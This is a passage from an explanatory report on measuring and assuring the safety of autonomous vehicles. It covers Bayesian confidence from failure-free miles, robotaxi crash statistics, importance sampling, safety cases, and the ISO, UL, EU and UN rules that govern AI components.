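The first condition on the prior is a confidence θ that the developers have reached their target ε. The second is a lower limit p<sub>l</sub> on any real vehicle's failure rate, since a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many priors satisfy both conditions. The method finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

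In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers (ε = 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> deaths per mile) and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are (p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). If nobody dies in n miles, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at ε and the other 10% just above p, because the unsafe car most likely to have a clean record is one that barely misses the limit. The confidence is then

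$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

The probability of a clean record after 69 million miles would be 0.99 for the safe car and 0.47 for the unsafe one. The confidence that the car is safe is then 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but driving it only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it takes θ as given. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That may support some confidence, but 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement over human drivers would be hard to justify this way.

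A single death greatly increases the required distance. With the floor p<sub>l</sub> that Zhao and colleagues use, 10<sup>−15</sup>, their formula requires about 1.56 billion miles after one death, a distance in which human drivers would cause about 17 deaths. The increase is so large because, under the worst-case prior after a death, a safe car would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. Raising the floor to 10<sup>−12</sup> reduces the distance to about 920 million miles. If there are no deaths, the choice of floor has almost no effect on the result.

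Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence carries over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last case, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor had a direct reason to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison with it.

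### Records that merge misses and false alarms

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to components that can fail in two ways, using the example of a runtime monitor that can miss a danger or intervene needlessly. As long as the monitor has had no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

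Recording the type of a single failure can prevent confidence in a monitor from ever recovering. Suppose the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, and the assessor has set a lower limit only on the total failure rate. A sceptic can then argue that a good monitor's rare failures would all be false alarms, so the miss proves that this monitor is bad, and no later record can restore confidence. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the sceptic can't make this argument, and confidence recovers after enough failure-free operation.

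The assessor with less information is therefore more confident. Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse records can make a claim dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Setting a separate floor for each kind of failure makes recovery possible again, but the assessor must then justify both floors.

### Robotaxi crashes and human crashes

Commercial robotaxis have now driven enough miles that crash counts can replace some of these calculations. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. The human crash rates give more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most.

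We reconstructed the table's counts from the published percentages and differences. The intervals follow from those counts if we treat the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
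| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain reductions of this size, but the evidence on serious injuries in single cities is sometimes thin. Waymo had no serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but only about two would be expected at the human rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so the table does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Even if nobody had died, the zero-failure rule would only show that the rate of fatal crashes is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers, including on freeways, at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that nobody could collect this much evidence before releasing the cars. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers,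 so the public bore the risk in the meantime. The rates are also averages over several years of software releases.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group funded by US insurers, has checked the comparison. It counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that this rate is 68% below the human rate. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the same study found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles there, in which average human drivers would have about two crashes.

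The study also gives some evidence on false alarms. If Waymo's cars often braked needlessly, other drivers should run into them more often. Smart Cities Dive reports that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars. That drop is smaller than the 91% drop in Waymo's cars rear-ending others, so needless braking may still cause some collisions.

The human baseline includes old cars without modern safety features, but the age of the cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of an insurance-claims study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers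 in the newest cars.

Reported driverless crashes injure people less often than human-driven ones partly because many driverless cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. An empty car does put fewer people at risk, but this part of the advantage is not evidence of better driving.

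Jang also warns against using tow-aways as a sign of severity, because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it has hardly any damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was.

Waymo's tables cover only crashes, with no rate of stalls per mile and no human baseline for stalls. The stall count from the San Francisco power cut came from the city's transport agency. The public has better figures for this fleet's serious injuries than for its task failures, although task failures are far easier to count. The injury and airbag figures do not include stalls that delay an ambulance.

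### Near misses and other stand-ins for harm

Developers who cannot wait for injuries often count something more frequent, such as hard braking or passing within a second of a collision. They then need a conversion factor:

$$\text{injuries per mile} = \text{near misses per mile} \times \Pr(\text{injury} \mid \text{near miss})$$

A fleet's injury rate is its near-miss rate multiplied by the number of injuries per near miss. Developers can measure the near-miss rate in weeks, but measuring the ratio of injuries to near misses to within 20% takes 96 injuries, the same number needed to measure the injury rate directly. Counting near misses therefore saves time only if the ratio for human drivers or an earlier version of the car also holds for the current version.

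Waymo's figures can be used to test that assumption, with minor crashes as the stand-in. At human rates, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes, or 5.7%, would involve a serious injury or a death. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. The prediction correctly showed an improvement over human drivers but overstated the remaining risk by a factor of about three. Empty cars may partly explain the difference, and Waymo may also report a larger share of its minor injuries than human drivers do.

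Here the error was on the safe side, but it won't necessarily be in other cases. A car that avoids every minor scrape could still fail to detect people lying in the road, and its record of minor scrapes would not reveal this.

Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are a weaker stand-in. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and recommended using the trends to plan tests. In the later paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on such trends. A company could halve its disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

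Detection scores can also serve as proxies for harmful failure rates, but the strongest evidence for this comes from Schreier and colleagues' driving experiment, which involved simulated crashes rather than real injuries.

### Importance sampling

In simulation, developers can make rare dangers common and correct for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on real streets and q(x) its probability in the simulator. With N simulated runs, the estimated probability of harm is

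$$\hat{U}^H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi^H(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The indicator π<sup>H</sup>(x) marks a harmful failure, as before. Re-weighting by region uses the same ratio to adapt test results to a new town. With importance sampling, we instead choose q in advance so that harmful runs are frequent.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every 100,000 real approaches, and the developers make this happen in half of the simulated ones. Each run in which the pedestrian steps out has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 10,000 runs produce 200 collisions, all with a pedestrian stepping out, the estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per approach. Ordinary sampling would need about 500 million runs to produce as many collisions.

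The 200 collisions make the estimate look precise to within about 14%, but that precision covers only the danger the developers chose to simulate. The other 5,000 runs were ordinary approaches without a collision, so by the zero-failure rule they show only that the risk in an ordinary approach is below 3/5,000, which is 1,500 times the estimate. The method therefore gives little protection against hazards nobody thought of. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the estimate is also half what it should be. Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed inputs.

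*TeraSim* (2025) estimated in simulation that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The test gave the planner the true positions of all objects, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. The human rate used, 1.86 per million miles, appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's page, a single fleet should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, about 3.3 per million miles in the United States, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using that rate lowers the ratio to about 1,300.

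### Adding up harms of different severity

Once developers have a rate λ<sub>s</sub> for each class of harm s, they can multiply it by a weight w<sub>s</sub> and add the results into one expected loss:

$$L = \sum_s w_s\,\lambda_s$$

Here are two versions of a car with invented weights and rates:

| Harm | Weight | Version A, per 100 million miles | Version B, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
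| Minor injury | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Serious injury | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Death | 500 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Expected loss | | 1,100 | 1,100 |

A and B have equal losses, although B kills 80% more people. Whether they are equally good depends on the weights. A would be better if a death had a weight of 1,000, and B would be better if it had a weight of 100.

Adding the harms together also does not solve the shortage of data. If the counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, the variance of the loss over 100 million miles is the sum of w<sub>s</sub>²λ<sub>s</sub>. For version A that is 400 + 4,000 + 250,000, so the single expected death contributes 98% of the variance. The standard deviation is about 500, almost half the expected loss.

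A single expected loss is useful when someone must make a trade-off and has accepted the weights. An insurer, for example, pays for scratches and deaths from the same fund and must set one premium. Separate rates are better when a regulator limits a particular class of harm, as in aviation, or when the evidence is much weaker for one class than for the others. They are also better when the harms fall on different people, since a pedestrian facing a higher risk of death does not benefit from fewer bruises among passengers.

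Weights are often unnecessary. Waymo's rates are lower than human drivers' rates in all three classes it reports, so any positive weights would favour its cars on those classes. Weights are needed when one kind of harm falls and another rises. If a software update prevents ten minor injuries a year but makes the cars block one more ambulance, someone has to decide whether delaying the ambulance is worse than the ten injuries.

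## How the measures are used in safety cases, standards and law

A developer who wants to put an automated car on public roads has to combine such measurements into a safety case, an argument that the car is safe enough. The safety case uses claims and evidence to connect a hazard to the behaviour of the system and its parts. Several standards describe how to build one, and regulators increasingly ask for one instead of setting a pass mark.

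### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Consider again the car that approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane at up to 50 km/h on a dry road. With a clear view from 50 metres, it can still stop if the detector misses her for up to 2.1 seconds. Here is a very short safety case with invented figures:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian who is standing in its lane |
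| System claim | This happens at most once in a million hours of driving |
| Component requirement | The detector misses the pedestrian for more than 2.1 seconds in at most one approach in 1,000 |
| Metric | Share of approaches with a miss longer than 2.1 seconds |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent recorded approaches without such a miss |

The component requirement depends on two other figures. The car comes up to a pedestrian standing in its lane once every 100 hours, and a separate emergency brake prevents 90% of the collisions that would follow from the detector's misses. If p is the probability of a miss that lasts too long, the system claim requires

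$$\frac{1}{100} \times p \times 0.1 \le 10^{-6} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 10^{-3}$$

By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 approaches without a dangerous miss are just enough to show this with 95% confidence.

The developer will probably have plenty of other test results, but only some of them bear on harm:

| Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| No miss longer than 2.1 seconds in 3,000 approaches | Harmful failures |
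| The emergency brake prevents 90% of collisions when the detector has missed someone | Harmful failures |
| A pedestrian stands in the lane once every 100 hours | Harmful failures |
| Recall of 98% on single images | Performance only |
| Average precision of 0.85 | Performance only |
| 99% of trips completed | Performance only |
| One needless hard braking every 500 hours | Performance, and also harm if another vehicle is close behind |

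The argument fails if the developer uses the 98% recall in place of the recorded approaches, because recall doesn't distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones. A detector with 98% recall may miss each pedestrian in a few scattered images, which is harmless. Or it may never detect 2% of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark coats. Then p is 0.02, or 20 times the limit, and the car hits someone about every 50,000 hours.

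Test results for the emergency brake can mislead in the same way. Suppose the brake stops the car for 90% of dummies on a test track in good light. That figure measures performance on the track, but the safety case requires the rate at which the brake works for people the detector misses. If it works for only half of them, collisions are five times as frequent as the track result would suggest.

The safety argument needs a separate branch for needless braking, with its own hazard (another vehicle hits the car from behind) and its own limit. Otherwise the developer could meet the limit on missed detections by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, and the argument would not account for the extra rear-end collisions.

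### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. For random hardware failures it suggests numerical targets, such as fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour at level D. For software it gives no target failure rate but recommends development and testing methods that get stricter with each level. A short circuit in the camera clearly falls under this standard, but a missed detection by a network working as trained is harder to fit in, because nothing has broken.

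ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification or performance is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. They also choose the acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) points out that the standard requires datasets that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

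ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies both standards' concerns to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the datasets throughout their life, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable and keep monitoring the component after release. The specification does not set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or anything else.

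UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. According to the National Academies, every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the safety case must cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations. The standard leaves the numerical thresholds to the developer.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York published in 2021, focuses on the learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and integrating it into the system. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and verification uses data that the model's developers have not seen. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so if the hazard list omits people who cross outside a crosswalk, a developer can follow every later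 stage correctly without noticing the omission.

| Document | Main concern | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Suggested targets for random hardware failures, none for software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Chosen by the developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Chosen by the developer |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole product | Chosen by the developer |
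| AMLAS | The safety argument for a learned component | Chosen by the developer |

The only suggested failure rates in this table are for parts that wear out at random. None covers the network's own mistakes, so two companies could follow all five documents and accept very different miss rates.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls for developers to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

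In the example, one indicator could be how often the car encounters a pedestrian standing in its lane. The safety case is based on one encounter every 100 hours. If the rate in the fleet records is one every 20 hours, the collision rate may be five times the claimed rate even though the detector performs as well as before. Measuring recall would not reveal this. Another indicator could be how often the emergency brake activates after the detector has missed a pedestrian. Under the safety case's assumptions, this should happen at most once every 100,000 hours, so two or three such events in the first 10,000 hours would be strong evidence against the safety case.

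Such indicators can warn of problems long before injury statistics do, but they cover only the claims they are tied to. For example, a car that drags a pedestrian while pulling over would not trigger any of them.

### An assurance study with its gaps

Sahu and Carlan tested how reliable a detector's score on an ordinary test set is as evidence. They first used a German collection of traffic sign images to test a network that recognizes stop signs. They measured the miss rate because missing a stop sign may cause worse accidents than reporting one that isn't there. The network missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images, which contained no snow, and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow.

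A runtime monitor reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9% of the images it let through. The study doesn't report how many images the monitor rejected, so the loss of availability could be small or very large.

The second example was a network that marks railway tracks and other objects in images taken from trains and trams. The researchers measured coverage, the share of possible combinations of two labels that occur in at least one image. The dataset contained 712 of the 714 combinations, or 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Artificial fog reduced the network's average overlap score from 57.7% to 43.9%, and random noise in the images reduced it to less than 5%. Near-complete coverage of the listed conditions therefore did not ensure that the network would work in conditions that were not on the list. Another limitation, which Sahu and Carlan acknowledge, is that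 a single image is enough to cover a combination.

The researchers used artificial snow and fog because they lacked the resources to collect real images, and they leave open whether artificial images can replace real ones. They also write that their metrics do not guarantee the properties they measure, and that the method is only as good as the metrics it uses. They leave for later work a complete argument that the test data are adequate.

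The study measures only component errors. A missed stop sign counts as one miss whether the car has another second to detect it or is already at the junction, and the railway score averages over categories such as sky, vegetation, people and rails. The researchers say that target values should come from the system's safety requirements, but neither example has such requirements. The results are good evidence that the original scores were too optimistic, but they don't measure how often a car would run a stop sign.

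### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines safety components partly by whether their failure can cause harm, which is close to the distinction between harmful failures and task failures. Under the definition as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The explanatory recitals exclude functions that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation.

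An emergency brake that detects pedestrians is a safety component under this definition, but software that only finds a faster route for the delivery robot is not. A pedestrian detector sold as an automation feature would presumably qualify under the second half of the definition, because its failure can injure someone.

The definition sorts components into two groups but provides no measure. AI in a safety component counts as high-risk if the product also needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The Act then requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to state the accuracy metrics in the instructions, but it sets no limit on harmful failures. A provider could state the stop sign network's 96.7% recall without mentioning snow, although other requirements on risk management and data should make that omission harder to justify.

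The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will not apply directly to cars. Road vehicles, aircraft and trains fall under Section B of the Act's first annex, and only a few of its articles apply to high-risk AI in those products. The Act affects them mainly indirectly, because the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing the rules for each sector. The EU's existing type-approval rules for automated driving require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

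When the EU first adopted those type-approval rules in 2022, they included an indicative criterion of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

### Machinery

Warehouse trucks and many mobile robots fall under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase fits a network with fixed parameters less well than it fits a component that keeps learning.

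The 2026 amendment also moved machinery into Section B. In principle, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

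Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves a two-year gap, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not contain. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows why the system failed.

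The objection about records is strong. Accident statistics will not include the event because nobody was injured, but a safety performance indicator should count it. The objection about the gap is weaker, because the AI Act's requirements for other products also start on 2 August 2028. Machinery will be regulated later or less strictly than those products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

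### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, including the EU members and Japan. The other, a parallel Global Technical Regulation, is open to countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States. These countries would have to put it into their own law.

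Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

Neither instrument rests on a single numerical limit. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the global regulation as relying on a safety case rather than one bright-line metric. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

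*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, January 2026) summarizes a draft that requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, whose crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to check, since nobody publishes a crash rate for competent and careful drivers.

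Manufacturers also have to show that their tests cover the operational design domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs requiring the safety case to state the methodology, metrics and targets for reasonable coverage. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests are together sufficient. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but this goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which include real-world testing. The coverage figure also depends heavily on the metric the manufacturer chooses, as with the railway dataset, which had 99.7% coverage but contained no fog.

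The details of regulation are still developing. A guidance document submitted to the UN forum in November 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to structure safety cases and what evidence should support each requirement. A Dutch discussion paper from October, also listed there, describes a system of regulation that would not require re-approval for every update of an AI model. This would save manufacturers a great deal of work, but someone would still have to check whether the old evidence applies to the retrained model.

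### Can component metrics support a quantitative claim?

The example safety case assumes that a detector's miss rate can support a claim about collisions per hour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* disputes this. It objects to treating software failures as random, and also argues that analysing parts one by one misses the hazards that arise from their interaction, and that a system can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous.

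It illustrates the last point with a requirement that an automated car move into the correct lane before a turn. A car with perfect lane detection could meet this requirement every time and still cut off other drivers. The corresponding safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². A lane-detection score can't show whether the car meets the safety requirement.

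Instead, it recommends a system-level risk assessment based on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard. Assessors identify hazards within a defined operational design domain and grade each one by severity and likelihood. The grades can still involve numbers. In one of its examples, an "occasional" hazard has a likelihood between 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup>. Where a hazard depends on a detector, the assessor needs a basis for choosing a grade, and the detector's error rate is an obvious one.

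Measured error rates may be the best evidence available for large networks. The National Academies note that formal proofs do not scale to these networks, so verification has to rely on tests, including tests that estimate error rates. Salay and colleagues tried to make such rates usable by connecting error patterns to crashes. The weakest step in their method was assuming that misses are independent, which developers can check.

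The two sides disagree most about figures such as average precision, and the critics are right about these, because a score per image has no fixed relation to harm. They disagree less about metrics such as the share of approaches with a miss longer than 2.1 seconds. This share can support a quantitative claim if the recordings represent the operating conditions and the developer has measured the rest of the chain, including the emergency brake. A test can also check a modest limit, such as one in 1,000 approaches. If the component had to meet a limit of one in 100 million by itself, the developer would need to test it on 300 million approaches, so the metric could only guide development.

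A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a car's detector misses pedestrians for too long in 2% of approaches, the safety case as written is wrong, whatever else is true of the car. Even if the detector never does so in 3,000 approaches, the claim that the car is safe still depends on every other step in the safety argument.

### Datasets that state the severity of harm

Most public datasets label objects but don't indicate how much harm an error would cause. The National Academies observed in 2025 that learned components are usually evaluated only on accuracy, and that few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses. They called for datasets that divide a task into scenarios and include the severity of the possible harm in each. Developers would then have to keep risk, the product of harm and probability, below a limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios.

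Here is how that could change the choice between two detectors for the delivery robot, with invented figures. An error on a quiet pavement has a severity of 1 and an error at a school gate has a severity of 100:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on quiet pavements | 1% | 5% |
| Error rate at school gates | 2% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy if 5% of scenes are school gates | 99.0% | 95.2% |
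| Risk if 5% of scenes are school gates | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Risk if 20% of scenes are school gates | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Detector A is more accurate, but only B is acceptable if the limit is 0.2 for any share of school gates between 5% and 20%.

The severity figures would be hard to agree on, and they would hold only for a stated vehicle and speed.

The National Academies also warn that a model built to handle every possible mix of scenarios may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. The delivery robot's dataset would need a score for completed deliveries as well to detect this.
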